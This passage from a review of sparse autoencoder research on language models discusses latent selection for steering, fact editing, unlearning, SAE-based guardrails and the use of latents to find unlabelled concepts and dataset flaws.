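Choosing better latents roughly doubled the score in all three models, and it needs no new dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparsity made little difference to steering once they had chosen good latents. Both results suggest that it makes sense to improve latent selection before training another architecture.

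The evidence that designs differ is stronger for editing facts. Matryoshka did best on SAEBench's RAVEL test, one of the metrics that the later audit found reliable. But SAEBench compares autoencoders with one another, so this result doesn't show that Matryoshka would edit facts better than prompting or finetuning.

### Steering and editing in applied work

Later benchmarks have not consistently favoured autoencoders. In CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, difference in means scored 84.5 when applied to the residual stream and 42.3 when applied to SAE latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the two versions used different layers, so the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone. They also describe a sentiment experiment on Gemma-2-2B in which an intervention raised the F1 score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another, so a comparison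 using a single prompt could be badly misleading.

Some applications use latents to remove information. LangSAE, also from 2026, removes the components that identify a text's language from multilingual embeddings, so that a search matches texts by meaning. LatDefuse edits latents to correct a model's answers after irrelevant documents have misled it. Computing the edit requires the correct answer token, so the method shows that a repair exists but can't produce one when the answer is unknown.

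### Unlearning

The first approach to unlearning was to find latents related to a dangerous topic and hold them at fixed values. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried this in 2024 on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to a summary by Kantamneni and colleagues, it was less effective than existing unlearning methods.

Holding latents at fixed values can also damage harmless answers when those latents fire on related but harmless text. Dynamic SAE Guardrails, from 2025, reduces this problem by classifying the input and intervening only when necessary. CRISP, from 2026, uses latents to guide changes to the model's weights, so it needs no controller while the model runs. This matters if users have the weights and could switch a controller off.

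These methods differ in how they intervene as well as in their dictionaries, so comparing their published scores doesn't show which autoencoder is best. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing methods on the same target knowledge, with the same tests of retained abilities and the same attempts to restore the lost knowledge by retraining. SAEBench holds the procedure constant, but the designs scored nearly the same on its unlearning test. The later audit left that test out, so the margin of error for small differences is unknown.

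### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

Training a supervised probe requires someone to name the concept and collect examples of it. An autoencoder can be trained without this work, and its latents can suggest concepts that the researcher had not considered. Peng and co-workers argued in 2025 that autoencoders are therefore still worth using to find unknown concepts, even if probes outperform them on known ones.

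Kantamneni and colleagues' own experiments provide some evidence for this. One of their datasets, CoLA, labels English sentences as grammatical or not. A latent from a dictionary of a million fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled as grammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with the label on 25% of them. All the classifiers were about equally accurate overall on the corrected labels. But the single latent did better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, probably because it had not been fitted to the wrong labels.

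In another dataset, the task was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. One latent reached an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. This led the researchers to a flaw in the data: the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space.

In both cases, the researchers later found that logistic regression could reveal the same problem. They count this against autoencoders, which is fair if the question is what each method can detect. But they already knew what to look for when they ran the regression, so the result doesn't show that someone using only logistic regression would have found the problem. A better test would be to hide flaws in several datasets, give one group latents and another ordinary probes, and compare how many flaws each group finds.

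Kantamneni and colleagues also list earlier successes. Smith and Brinkmann used an autoencoder to find undesirable features in a preference model, which scores responses during training. Karvonen and colleagues removed latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code), and outperformed the baselines when labelled data were scarce. Each is a single case, and the baselines varied in quality.

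Discovery also depends on interpreting latents correctly. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. Steering gives a second check, because a latent that makes the model write about Italy is unlikely to be only about researchers. Jørgensen and Hansen consider this a better reason to steer with latents than controlling a model in production, where they regard steering as a form of controlled damage.

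Even successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses the latent that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and co-workers in which an edited direction had two parts. One tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Editing them together changed the answer through a pathway the model had not been using.
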